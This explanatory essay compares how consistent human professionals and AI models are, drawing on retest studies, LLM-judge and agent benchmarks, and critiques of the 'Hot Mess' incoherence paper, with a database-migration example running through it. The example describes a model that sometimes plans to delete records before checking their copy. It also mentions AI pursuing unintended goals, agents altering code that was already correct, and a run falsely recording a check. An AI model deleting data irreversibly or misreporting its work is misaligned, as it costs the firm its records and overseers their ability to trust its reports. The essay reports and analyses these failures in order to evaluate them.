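The fingerprint study is the most detailed. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene with one from a known person and decides that they match, that they don't, or that there is too little information to tell. Ulery and colleagues knew the true answer for every pair.

| First decision | Decisions retested | Same decision about seven months later |
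|---|---|---|
| Correct match | 265 | 89.1% |
| Correct exclusion | 470 | 90.6% |
| No conclusion, prints from the same finger | 527 | 90.9% |
| No conclusion, prints from different fingers | 175 | 73.1% |
| Wrong exclusion | 226 | 30.1% |

Most changes were between a definite answer and no conclusion, but some were complete reversals. Of the 265 correct matches, examiners later changed 20 to no conclusion and 9 to a wrong exclusion.

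The last row of the table shows that examiners repeated 30% of their wrong exclusions. If a wrong exclusion came from a settled misreading of the print, the same examiner would repeat it nearly every time, so most of these mistakes reflect variance rather than bias. But 30% is well above the 8.8% rate at which the same examiners wrongly excluded matching prints in the first round, so the errors cluster to some extent on particular prints or particular examiners.

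Examiners also changed their decisions more often on hard cases. They repeated 92% of the matches they had rated medium or easier, and 69% of those they had rated difficult. In the first round, examiners had agreed unanimously on whether to declare a match for 257 of the 389 same-finger pairs in the retest. On the retest, examiners changed that choice on 2 of those 257 pairs, compared with 44 of the other 132. A test built from the unanimous pairs would have made the profession look almost perfectly consistent. Ulery and colleagues deliberately chose challenging pairs, although most participants thought they were representative of casework.

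Some of the examiners had also seen the same crime-scene print twice within the first round, typically a week apart. They made the same decision about whether the print was good enough to support a match 92.2% of the time, compared with 89.7% after seven months. Most of the variation therefore appeared within days, so seven more months of experience is unlikely to explain much of it.

The software professionals varied much more. Grimstad and Jørgensen found that the higher estimate in each pair exceeded the lower by an average of 71% and a median of 50%. One participant estimated the same task at 80 hours in one session and 30 in another. All seven had at least one task where one estimate was at least double the other, and only 7 of the 42 pairs matched exactly.

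Learning does not seem to explain the inconsistency either. The 42 first estimates in the published data add up to 411 hours and the 42 second estimates to 416. If the participants had become wiser or more cautious over the three months, the totals should have differed more. The increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, as one would expect of occasion noise. For the same reason, adding up each person's six estimates reduced the typical inconsistency from 50% to 36%.

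The study was small, with seven people and six tasks, and the researchers picked most of the participants because their estimates in an earlier experiment had been unusually good or unusually poor. An estimate of hours is also only one part of a plan. A person can change an estimate from 30 hours to 80 and still intend the same steps in the same order, or keep the estimate and change the steps. The study is the closest of these to the engineer's work and gives good reason to expect that the engineer's forecasts would vary a good deal, but it can't show how often the engineer would put a deletion before a check.

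There is also no general figure for how much people vary on the same task. Ashton (2000), in *A review and analysis of research on the test–retest reliability of professional judgment*, found research concentrated in four areas: medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Average reliability differed between these areas. The studies also varied greatly in design and quality, and Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". Grimstad and Jørgensen cite later work in which weather forecasters were far more consistent than stockbrokers, but they found no study of software professionals before their own.

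### Human judgments as samples

Long gaps and forgetting can't account for all of this, because people also change their answers within minutes. In experiments reviewed by Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues in *Noise in Cognition*, people who chose between two gambles of similar expected value reversed their preference about 25% of the time when they faced the same choice again. People tend to become more cautious over many such choices, but even after researchers allowed for that, more than 14% of repeated responses were inconsistent. In one experiment, participants were still changing their answers between the 11th and 12th repetition, when they should have had little left to learn.

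Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, told participants that they would be asked the same question several times in a row, and a large majority still varied their answers. Participants may have been close to indifferent between the options, or may have preferred to hedge by varying their choices. People can therefore be inconsistent even when they remember their earlier answers, and some of that inconsistency is deliberate.

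People are least consistent when the options are nearly equal in value, and much more consistent when one is clearly better. Similarly, rounding in a model's calculations changes its output only when its top options are nearly tied.

Sanborn and colleagues offer a theory of why human judgment varies in this way. A brain would need far too much computation to work out the probability of every possible explanation or outcome. They propose that it instead considers a limited number of possibilities, moving from one to another partly at random, and bases its judgment on those it has reached. On another occasion it would reach different ones. On this view, a person's judgment is a draw from a distribution, much as each of the firm's five plans was a draw from the model's. The theory would also explain why averaging two estimates from the same person can help.

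Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from an experiment by Drugowitsch and colleagues, which Sanborn and colleagues describe. Participants combined several uncertain visual cues to reach a decision, and saw the same sequences of cues more than once, so the researchers could separate mistakes that recur from random ones. After setting aside errors of eyesight and of pressing the wrong key, they attributed about two-thirds of the departures from ideal reasoning to random variation in the reasoning itself.

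The parallel with a language model has limits. A model's fresh runs are independent. In the process that Sanborn and colleagues describe, each possibility tends to resemble the one before it, so two answers given close together contain less information than two independent draws. They also acknowledge that the noise may instead be a flaw in how brains are built. Most of the evidence comes from quick perceptual tasks and simple gambles, whereas an engineer who works on a plan for two days, with notes and past projects at hand, has many chances to discard a poor first idea. The theory makes it plausible that the engineer has a range of possible plans, but the firm can't tell from it how wide that range is.

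### Comparing people and models on similar tasks

Studies of people usually report how often two judgments agree, while the agent studies report outcome consistency. For judgments with two possible results, it is easy to convert one into the other. If a person says yes to a case with probability p, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A little algebra then gives

outcome consistency = 2 × (share of repeated judgments that match) − 1

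The fingerprint examiners' 89.7% agreement on whether a print was usable converts to a score of 0.79. The most accurate agent that Rabanser and colleagues tested scored 0.81 after correction for the small number of runs. The tasks are unrelated, so the similar scores mean little, but the examiners' result shows that trained professionals can score about 0.8 on difficult cases.

A better comparison would use the same task. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mark handwritten exam papers from a university computer graphics course. The agent marked 15 of the papers twice, about a week apart, in fresh sessions with the same marking scheme. Its two totals for a paper differed by 0.78 marks out of 20 on average, and by 2 marks at most. On a question that asked for drawings, it gave the same mark both times on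 only 5 of the 15 papers.

AlGhamdi reports an intraclass correlation of 0.96 between the two sessions, which means that roughly 96% of the variation in marks comes from differences between papers rather than between sessions. The correlation depends on how varied the papers are. The totals here ran from about 5 to about 17, with a standard deviation of nearly 4 marks. If the students had been closer in ability, with a standard deviation of 1 mark, the same inconsistency in marking would have produced a correlation of only about 0.64.

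AlGhamdi, who taught the course, also marked the 15 papers by hand, but only once. The agent's first set of marks differed from AlGhamdi's by an average of 1.45 marks, almost twice the difference between the agent's own two sets. The 1.45 includes both markers' occasion noise and the agent's more generous marking, which added 1.18 marks per paper, so it doesn't show that the agent is more consistent than the professor. Separating out the professor's occasion noise would require a second round of human marking.

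### Agreement between people is not agreement with oneself

Research on models as judges of text has the same gap. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) asked three open models to evaluate the same texts on three separate runs. They measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The models scored 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79 when deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source, and 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 when picking the better of two chatbot conversations.

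Human experts who rated summaries for one of the benchmarks had an agreement of 0.41 in their first round and 0.71 in their second, on a similar scale. The best model's higher figure of 0.79 doesn't show that it is the more consistent judge, because the experts' figures compare different people with each other and so include level and pattern noise, while the model's includes only the equivalent of occasion noise. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that the existing benchmarks have no data on whether human annotators agree with themselves.

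The fingerprint study measured both kinds of disagreement, which suggests how large the distortion can be. On prints from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another's. Using disagreement between examiners to estimate one examiner's inconsistency would have overstated it by a factor of about 1.4. The factor would be larger in a field where people hold firm but different opinions.

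*Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, a summary from Nanyang Technological University, describes experiments by Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, published as *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025). When given identical scenarios repeatedly, models were much more consistent than people. But the summary counts both differences between people and changes in one person's mind as human noise, so the comparison doesn't isolate occasion noise, which is only the variation within one person. The summary also reports that the models reacted more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario. A model could therefore look very steady when the firm resends one prompt, but much less so when two employees describe the same job in their own words.

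### Easy cases, close cases and averages

The choice of cases can bias a comparison as much as the choice of measure. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models pairs of answers to 29 questions and asked 50 times which answer was better. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict for that question. Yagubyan chose answers of nearly equal quality because obvious differences would have made the models look more consistent than they are. Even so, consistency varied widely between questions. Each model gave the same verdict every time on about three questions in ten, while on one question 56% of a model's verdicts differed from its most common one.

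These close calls can be compared with the gambles, where people reversed themselves about 25% of the time. If 13.6% of verdicts depart from the majority, two runs picked at random disagree at most about 24% of the time, which is similar to the human rate. However, part of the variation came from a changed prompt, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials and the judges' verdicts often depended on which answer came first. Both judges were also small models, well behind the current ones, and comparing two essays is a different task from choosing between two gambles.

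Averaging can mislead in the same way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports correlations of at least 0.965 between runs when models fill in a personality questionnaire. For people, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between answers that 2,058 participants gave to the same 49 questions about four weeks apart. The first figure is for scores that combine many questions, however, and the second is for single answers. Combining answers cancels out much of the noise. If a set of questions all measure the same attitude and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average over k of them is

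k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one question. With r = 0.61, an average over 18 questions would reach about 0.965. Models also look less steady one question at a time. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers three questions that 50 models answered twice with identical prompts. Their answers matched exactly in 70.5% of cases and had a correlation of 0.55. Three questions are too few to say that people are the steadier respondents, but the apparent gulf between 0.965 and 0.61 has largely gone.

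### When a person's variation passes through a model

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used the same US survey to study both people and models. The survey asked 3,712 people in 2007, and again in 2009, how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers, and 41% chose a different answer the second time. Bakshi and colleagues then described 800 of these households to seven models and asked what percentage of each household's financial assets should be in stocks.

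For 200 of the households, the researchers sent each prompt twice. The recommended percentage differed between the two runs by an average of 0.6 to 4.2 points, depending on the model. They also replaced each household's 2007 risk answer with its 2009 answer, keeping the facts about the household fixed. This changed the recommended percentage by 10 to 16 points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households that had changed their answer.

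The 41% and the 0.6 to 4.2 points are not a fair comparison of how consistent people and models are. The people answered two years apart, on either side of the 2008 financial crisis, and some had good reason to feel differently about risk. Drawing on a separate study that retested people after six months, Bakshi and colleagues estimate that noise accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in how answers changed, and real changes of attitude for the rest. The 41% also counts people who switched between four options, while the 0.6 to 4.2 points measure the size of a shift in a percentage. And the people were clients describing themselves, while the models were advisers. A fair test of human advisers would show them the same client file twice, and Bakshi and colleagues state that they don't claim models advise worse than people.

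The study does establish that a model can be very consistent on a fixed prompt and still give inconsistent advice, because the person who supplies the prompt varies. In March the firm's engineer might write that customers can tolerate a few hours of downtime, and in September that downtime must be as short as possible. The model could then return two quite different plans, each a reasonable response to its brief. In a scripted test, Bakshi and colleagues found a fairly simple remedy, which was to ask the client a clarifying question before the model gave advice when the client's latest answer differed from an earlier one. With this question, a mistaken answer that the client then corrected moved the advice by only 1.9 points, instead of 33.5. The advice still followed changes that the client confirmed.

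### Designing a like-for-like test

Even with identical cases and scoring, a person and a model make their second attempts under different conditions. A person who remembers the first answer may repeat it to be consistent, which hides variation. After seven months, work and life experience can also change a person's answers in ways that aren't noise. A short gap therefore tends to make people look more consistent than they are, while a long one tends to overstate their noise. Neither problem affects a fresh run of a model that the supplier hasn't updated.

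*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) uses a design that avoids several of the other problems. People and models answered the same reading questions three times each, in random order, with the same instruction to answer in one word. A respondent counted as stable on a question if all three answers were right or all three were wrong. This compares each person with themselves, on the same questions the models answered. The weak point is memory, since a participant could recognize a question on its third appearance.

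For planning, the firm would have to combine methods from these studies. Like the retests of professionals, it would disguise the repeated briefs and leave several months between attempts. It would give the model the same briefs in the same two versions. It would include both routine and awkward migrations and report them separately. Comparing results at two different gaps, as the fingerprint study allowed, would give some idea of how much memory and experience matter.

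### What the engineer's two answers can show

The firm has done none of this. It has one plan from March and one from September, and neither was plan C. If the engineer would propose plan C with probability p on any occasion, and the two occasions are independent, the chance of seeing no plan C is (1 − p)². This falls to 5% when p is about 0.78, so by the usual 95% standard the firm can rule out only rates above about 78%. The same calculation shows that this limit falls slowly as the firm collects more answers.

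| Answers collected, none of them plan C | Highest rate of plan C not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The model produced plan C once in five runs, so its corresponding limit is 66%. Based on repeated answers alone, the firm can rule out less about the engineer than about the model, even though the model has proposed the dangerous plan and the engineer never has. If the engineer remembered the March answer in September, the two answers are even weaker evidence than the calculation assumes.

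No sensible manager believes that the engineer would delete unchecked records three times in four. That judgment has to rest on evidence other than repeated testing, such as the engineer's record on past migrations. Running 59 disguised retests at three-month intervals would take almost 15 years if each covered a single migration.

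## Deciding which differences between plans matter

The firm's model produced three different plans in five runs, but the number of different plans is a poor measure of risk. Fifty rewordings of plan A would do no harm, while moving one step could make the firm lose its customer records. The firm has to separate harmless differences from harmful ones before it counts variation against the model or the engineer.

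### Five questions to ask about differing plans

Someone who knows the firm's systems can take the plans two at a time and ask these questions in order.

| Question | Example | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do the plans differ only in wording? | "Copy the records" and "Duplicate every row" | Ignore the difference |
| 2. Do they reach the same result by equally good routes? | Copying the orders before the invoices, or after them | Accept either plan |
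| 3. Do the instructions leave the choice open? | Allowing an hour of downtime when the prompt doesn't mention downtime | Complete the instructions and run the prompt again |
| 4. Is one plan worse than the other? | Checking a hundred records instead of all of them | Trust the system less, in proportion to the likely loss |
| 5. Does either plan cross a hard limit? | Deleting the only good copy of a record | Don't let the system act unattended where it could do this |

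The firm should ask the question about hard limits separately for each plan, even when the answer to an earlier question has already explained the difference between them. Two plans can differ only in wording and both delete the records.

The firm should set a standard for "equally good" before anyone reads the plans. For a migration, the standard might cover how many records could be lost, how long customers would be offline, what the work would cost, and whether the firm could undo the migration if something failed. Without a standard, a reviewer may just prefer the more familiar plan. It also helps if the reviewer doesn't know whether the model or the engineer wrote each plan.

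### Sorting plans A, B and C

Plan A switches all customers at once and plan B switches them in stages, so the plans differ in substance. Whether they are equally good depends on the firm. A fault that appears after the switch affects every customer under plan A but only the first group under plan B. However, plan B requires both servers to accept changes and stay synchronized for a while, which some software can't do.

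The firm didn't specify in its prompt how much disruption customers could accept or whether the software could run on two databases at once. The variation between plans A and B therefore reflects a gap in the instructions and is little reason to trust the model less. The firm can add the missing facts and run the prompt again. If both plans still appear, the reviewer can compare them on quality. The same reasoning applies to the engineer's change from plan A in March to plan B in September, since the manager may have left out the same facts.

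If the copy is incomplete, the early deletion in plan C destroys the only version of whatever is missing. That is the model's error, even though the prompt never told it to keep the old records. A gap in the prompt only excuses choices that a competent person might make on a reasonable reading of the request, and no reasonable reading of "move the records" allows for losing them. An explicit ban on early deletion is still worth adding, though the firm would then have to measure how often the model follows it.

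Suppose that one copy in fifty is incomplete and that plan C really does come up in one run out of five. A model that carried out its own plans would then permanently lose records in one migration out of 250. A firm might never see this in testing, but one that ran a migration every week could expect it about once in five years. This loss is more serious than the inconvenience that the difference between A and B can cause.

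Evidence from agents suggests that many differences are harmless. Yagubyan also graded the 1,140 runs in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* and found 77.1% correct. When a model called nearly the same tools in the same order each time, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the sequence varied more. Variation in the arguments passed to the tools was not clearly related to correctness. For example, an agent might look up "Alice" on one run and "alice" on another, and find the same person.

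The grading itself partly produced the result for tool sequences. A run counted as correct only if it used every tool the task required, so an agent that sometimes skipped a required tool lost points for both consistency and correctness. The result for arguments comes from simple office tasks and may not apply to a migration, where an argument also determines whether a tool checks every record or only a hundred.

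### Error-incoherence

The five questions sort the differences between particular plans. Over many tasks, the firm may also want to know how much of a system's error comes from variation and how much the system repeats every time. Since error is squared bias plus variance, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, define a ratio that they call error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ (squared bias + variance)

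A score of 0 means the system makes the same error every time. A score of 1 means its average answer is right and all of its error is scatter. Of the three planners who estimated how long the database would take to copy, P always said 14 hours and would score 0/16 = 0. R would score 4/8 = 0.5, and Q would score 4/4 = 1. Q was the most accurate of the three, so a high score doesn't mean a system is bad. The score measures the share of a system's error that is scatter, not the size of the error.

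In a January 2026 paper, Hägele and colleagues asked how very capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system might steadily pursue a goal its makers did not intend, which would appear as bias, or it might behave like a "hot mess" and take actions that serve no goal, which would appear as variance. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all released in 2025.

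The tasks included two multiple-choice exams, GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), and SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software bugs. The researchers also asked models about safety matters, such as whether they would accept changes to their goals. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the exams, they also varied the worked examples before each question, so their variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as variation between identical runs.

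The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on every type of task when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also split the answers to each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had markedly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Giving models a larger allowance for reasoning had a much smaller effect, slightly lowering error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

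The results for model size are mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, they became more accurate on all groups of MMLU questions. Their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to copy a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

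The paper also reports a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organizations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. These are only impressions, but they show that people don't assume ability brings steadiness, even in other people.

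### Objections to the measure

The ratio can rise when a system improves. On SWE-bench, Hägele and colleagues record which of a task's software tests the agent's code passes. If the code passes a particular test on a share p of runs, then

squared bias = (1 − p)², variance = p(1 − p), and total error = 1 − p

so error-incoherence for that test is exactly p. An agent that goes from passing on 10% of runs to passing on 90% has improved enormously, but its error-incoherence has risen from 0.1 to 0.9.

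*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) identifies a related problem with the exam results. To find a model's average answer, Hägele and colleagues use a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. When each run gives a single letter, this average falls almost entirely on the most common letter. If m is the share of runs that give the most common answer and g is the share that give the right one, error-incoherence for the question is roughly (1 − m) ÷ (1 − g). Ten runs of one question could turn out as follows.

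| Right answer | Most common wrong answer | Other wrong answers | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A model's error-incoherence score is 1 whenever its most common answer is the right one, even if it rarely gives any other. A model that is right nine times out of ten therefore scores higher than one that is right three times out of ten, even though the first model's answers vary less. Hägele and colleagues add up variance and error over many questions before dividing variance by error, which gives little weight to questions with few errors but doesn't remove the problem. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* compared the largest and smallest models in each family and found higher error-incoherence in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, while four alternative measures all fell with size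 in every family.

This seriously weakens the claim that larger models become less coherent on hard questions. It weakens the finding about length less, because models were less accurate on the questions that took longer, which should have lowered their error-incoherence, yet it rose. In the exam tests, Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter, so the formula above doesn't describe their results.

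The cause of the length effect is still uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that the experiments don't settle how to interpret the relation between reasoning length and error-incoherence. Comparing longer and shorter answers to the same question helps, but a run may be long because the model got confused early and kept trying to recover, which would make length a symptom of the confusion. Whatever the cause, the firm would be unwise to test an agent on five-step jobs and assume the same consistency on a forty-step migration.

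RobertM, in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper and its publicity switch between the technical and ordinary meanings of "incoherence". In ordinary English, a system that answers correctly nine times out of ten is not incoherent. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that the ratio combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

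For someone deciding whether to trust a plan, the more basic limitation is that the ratio does not measure harm. It counts plan C as variation around a sound average, just as it would an estimate that is an hour too long.

### Whether variation warns of failure

Even harmless variation might be a useful warning if a system varies more on tasks it is likely to get wrong. Mehta tested this with 8,000 runs in which agents searched a set of short documents and combined facts from several of them to answer questions. Mehta classed a question as consistent if an agent used at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs, and as inconsistent if the agent used four or more.

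| Model | Accuracy overall | On consistent questions | On inconsistent questions | Gap among easy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | −0.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 6.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 16.5 points |

All four models were less accurate where their actions varied more. Much of this gap in accuracy arises because hard questions cause both variation and mistakes. Among questions that the models usually got right, the gap shrank for every model and vanished for Claude. In a second check, which adjusted for difficulty across all questions, variation was again unrelated to accuracy for Claude and only weakly related for GPT-5 and Llama.

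Mehta also measured how well variation separates wrong answers from right ones. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen failure shows more variation than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.78 for Gemini, 0.71 for Llama, 0.69 for GPT-5 and 0.62 for Claude, the reverse of their order by accuracy. With only four models, this could be a coincidence, but it would make sense for variation to become a weaker sign of error as a system improves, because the errors that remain may be ones it makes every time. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where its actions were consistent, compared with 25% of Llama's.

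Variation between runs was still a better warning than the model's stated confidence. After each run, Mehta had three of the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings scored between 0.48 and 0.55, close to guessing, while variation on the same questions scored between 0.65 and 0.74. If the firm's model gives several different plans for one migration and nearly the same plan for another, the engineer should look harder at the first, but the firm shouldn't skip the check on the second.

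### Consistent and wrong

*Confident and Wrong* (2026) shows how often agents can repeat a mistake. It ran four models five times each on 50 real bugs from Python projects and checked every fix with the projects' own tests. GPT-5 submitted a fix on every run, but only 44% of its fixes passed. Llama 4 submitted one on 99% of runs and solved the bug on 18%. GPT-5 submitted a failing fix on all five runs for 19 of the 50 bugs, and Llama 4 did so for 33. These bugs accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's.

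In one example, a program was wrongly converting a type of data, and the right fix was to remove four lines. On all five runs, Claude read the bug report as a request to add a warning and leave the behavior alone, taking 30 to 50 steps each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake on all five runs in about seven steps. At least three of the four models failed just as consistently on seven of the bugs, so comparing answers across models wouldn't always have exposed the error either.

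Consistency and success were somewhat related across the four models. Claude varied least in the number of steps it took and solved the most bugs, at 65%, while Llama 4 varied most and solved the fewest. But Gemini varied more than GPT-5 and still solved more bugs, 50% against 44%. A more consistent system repeats its usual interpretation of a task more reliably, which helps only if that interpretation is right.

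The same paper tested what agents do when the right action is to do nothing. The agents received code that already contained the fix, along with the original bug report. All four models changed the correct code on most runs. Similarly, if a colleague had already moved part of a firm's database, an agent could copy everything again on every run. Its runs would look consistent even though each one repeated the same mistake.

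Models that grade other models' work can also be consistent and wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 short answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama-3-8B gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Nine people who scored the same answers agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between any two of them. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the human average, at 0.28 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen.

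Llama was the more consistent judge but the less accurate one, with scores that were 23 points too high on average. Subtracting 23 from every score would correct the average, but the correlation would stay at 0.28 because the answers would remain in the same inaccurate order. Both judges are old and small, and current models may do much better, but the same logic applies to any judge. If the firm used a model to compare migration plans and got the same verdict three times, that would show only that the verdict was repeatable.

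### Stability when the framing changes

Rerunning an identical prompt can also miss instability that describing the same job differently would reveal. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, tested this with choices between values, such as security and personal freedom. Each prompt named two values, a professional field, a level of severity and a deadline. Eight models, run at temperature zero, each wrote dilemmas to fit these conditions and chose a side, with five versions of each dilemma.

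When Lee repeated some of the prompts three to four weeks later, the models made the same choice 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But they made the same choice across all five versions of a dilemma in only 57% to 69% of cases. Lee concludes that a dilemma's framing causes much more instability than randomness does.

The two ranges are not directly comparable, because it is harder for five answers to agree than for two. If five answers split four to one, six of the ten pairs match, and if they split three to two, four of the ten match. Two versions of the same dilemma would therefore match roughly 74% to 83% of the time for the least consistent model, and 82% to 88% for the most consistent. Framing still matters on this comparison, but the gap is much smaller than it appears from the published figures.

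Lee also reports that at least three of the five choices agreed in every case, and treats this as evidence of stable preferences, but with only two options, at least three of any five answers must agree, even if the model chooses at random. Better evidence of real preferences is that choices between very different values hardly ever changed. Most of the changes involved values that are close together, such as security and concern for everyone's welfare, where a small detail could reasonably change the choice.

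The models also wrote the dilemmas, so two versions could differ in ways that justify different choices. The study therefore doesn't establish how often models contradict themselves on equivalent questions. A fairer test would use scenarios that people had written in advance and checked for equivalence.

The greatest danger for the firm is that the AI respects a hard limit only under some descriptions of the job. It might never choose plan C when the brief stresses how valuable the records are, but choose it often when the brief mentions a full disk and a lease that ends on Sunday, because deleting the old records early would free up space and save time. The firm should therefore write several honest versions of the brief, including some in which the forbidden action would be convenient, and check that the AI never takes that action in any run of any version.

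### What consistency should mean

We can reasonably expect a planner, human or machine, to keep the same aims, limits and quality from one plan to the next, though the steps may differ. In the migration, the aim is that every record reaches the new server and customers can use it on Monday. The limit is that nobody deletes a record before checking its copy. Quality means that the firm could accept even the worst plan, so a good average can't make up for an occasional very poor one.

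By this standard, the engineer's two plans are consistent with each other, and so are the four runs that gave plans A and B, but the run that gave plan C is not consistent with them. The standard also catches errors that comparing the runs with each other would miss, such as all five plans leaving out the nightly billing program.

Aims, limits and quality should also carry over from one job to the next. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) examined 9,191 attempts by six agents to fix software bugs. The researchers trained a program to predict whether an attempt would succeed from twelve features, such as its length and the share of steps spent on searching, editing or testing. They then scored how similar attempts were in how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction, with 1 meaning the same pattern. An agent based on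 a large Llama model averaged 0.35 for repeated attempts at one bug but only 0.07 across different bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 0.8 on both.

The size of that contrast depends heavily on the method. When Banerjee and Raichura compared the twelve features directly, the overall scores of all six agents fell between 0.28 and 0.54, and the advantage of the Claude and GPT models disappeared. The Llama agents also shared a scaffold that may account for some of the difference. A high score across tasks isn't always desirable, since a good engineer handles a small database differently from a large one. But steadiness on one job doesn't guarantee steadiness on the next, so a firm that has seen an agent check every copy in one migration still has to find out whether it does so in others.

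Sometimes the steps themselves matter. If the support team has told customers that the service will be down from two to four on Sunday morning, a switch in stages would break that promise even if it were technically just as good. An auditor may need the firm to follow an approved procedure exactly. In such cases, the firm should write the required steps into the instructions. Any departure from them is then an error, even if the records arrive safely.

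## Whether equal variation justifies equal trust

Suppose the firm runs its disguised retests and finds that the model and the engineer each produce an acceptable plan for 98% of migrations, that their plans vary equally from one attempt to the next, and that their failures do equal damage. For one more migration like those in the test, the firm should expect the same loss from either, so it has no reason to rely on one more than the other. The differences among the model's first five runs are no longer a reason to trust it less, because the engineer's plans vary just as much.

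Miessler (2025) argues in *Stop Judging AI Using Standards You Don't Apply to Humans* that people who dismiss AI for its variable output apply a standard that their own experts would fail. If one security expert assessed the same target ten times over a few months, Miessler argues, the results would vary massively. The studies of professionals support the claim about variation, but two workers can be equally successful and equally variable and still differ in ways that matter to an employer.

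In *New Paper*, a blog post about their tests of agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write that people call a coworker reliable when that person gets the same thing right every time, copes when conditions are poor, admits to being unsure, and makes mistakes that others can usually fix. Only the first of these qualities concerns variation between attempts.

### Memory and commitment

Even if an engineer and a model vary equally, the model's variation can cause more trouble because it can happen in the middle of a job, while the engineer's tends to happen between jobs. If an engineer proposes plan A on Tuesday, the support team may have told customers when to expect downtime by Saturday. The engineer still remembers plan A and knows that a change would need explaining. A fresh run of a model that proposed plan A has no record of it and can produce plan B without any sign that this is a change.

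The firm can largely fix this by supplying the memory itself, either by pasting the approved plan into Saturday's prompt or by letting the agent keep notes between runs. Rabanser and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that agents could explore different strategies during development and then follow one consistent plan in use. The firm could also turn the approved plan into an ordinary script, which leaves the model nothing to vary.

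Putting plan A in the prompt makes the model much more likely to follow it, but a note doesn't bind a model the way a promise binds a person, so the firm would still have to measure how often runs depart from the plan. Notes can also spread a mistake. If Tuesday's run wrongly recorded that it had checked the copy, every later run would start from that false statement and would repeat what had been a rare error.

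Smith (2025), in *AI is Not the Same Person*, draws the stronger conclusion that a series of correct answers from an AI is only luck. Smith compares prompting an AI to calling a support line where either an expert or a much weaker colleague may pick up. The comparison captures the experience well, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a long series of good answers is evidence that the expert takes most of the calls. The firm still can't predict which call will reach the colleague, just as it can't predict from the engineer's record which day will be a bad one.

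People also improve after a failure. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review of research on patients and medical staff, describes two studies in which patients felt that people learn from their mistakes and that AI systems can't grow in the same way. These patients were roughly right about a model that its supplier leaves unchanged. An engineer who once lost a database will probably check every copy from then on, whereas a fresh run is as likely to choose plan C after the disaster as before it. The firm has to correct this by adding an instruction or a check, which then applies to every later run. The firm may lose what the engineer learned if the engineer leaves.

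### Responsibility and the Air Canada ruling

An engineer who deletes the only copy of the customer records may lose a job and a reputation, while a model that does the same loses nothing. It seems reasonable to feel safer with someone who has something to lose, since fear of the consequences makes a person double-check before deleting anything.

The engineer's 98% already reflects the effect of worrying about the consequences, and the model reached the same score without worrying. Trusting the model less because it doesn't worry would therefore count the engineer's care twice. This argument still has some force in situations the tests didn't cover, where a worried engineer might stop and ask somebody.

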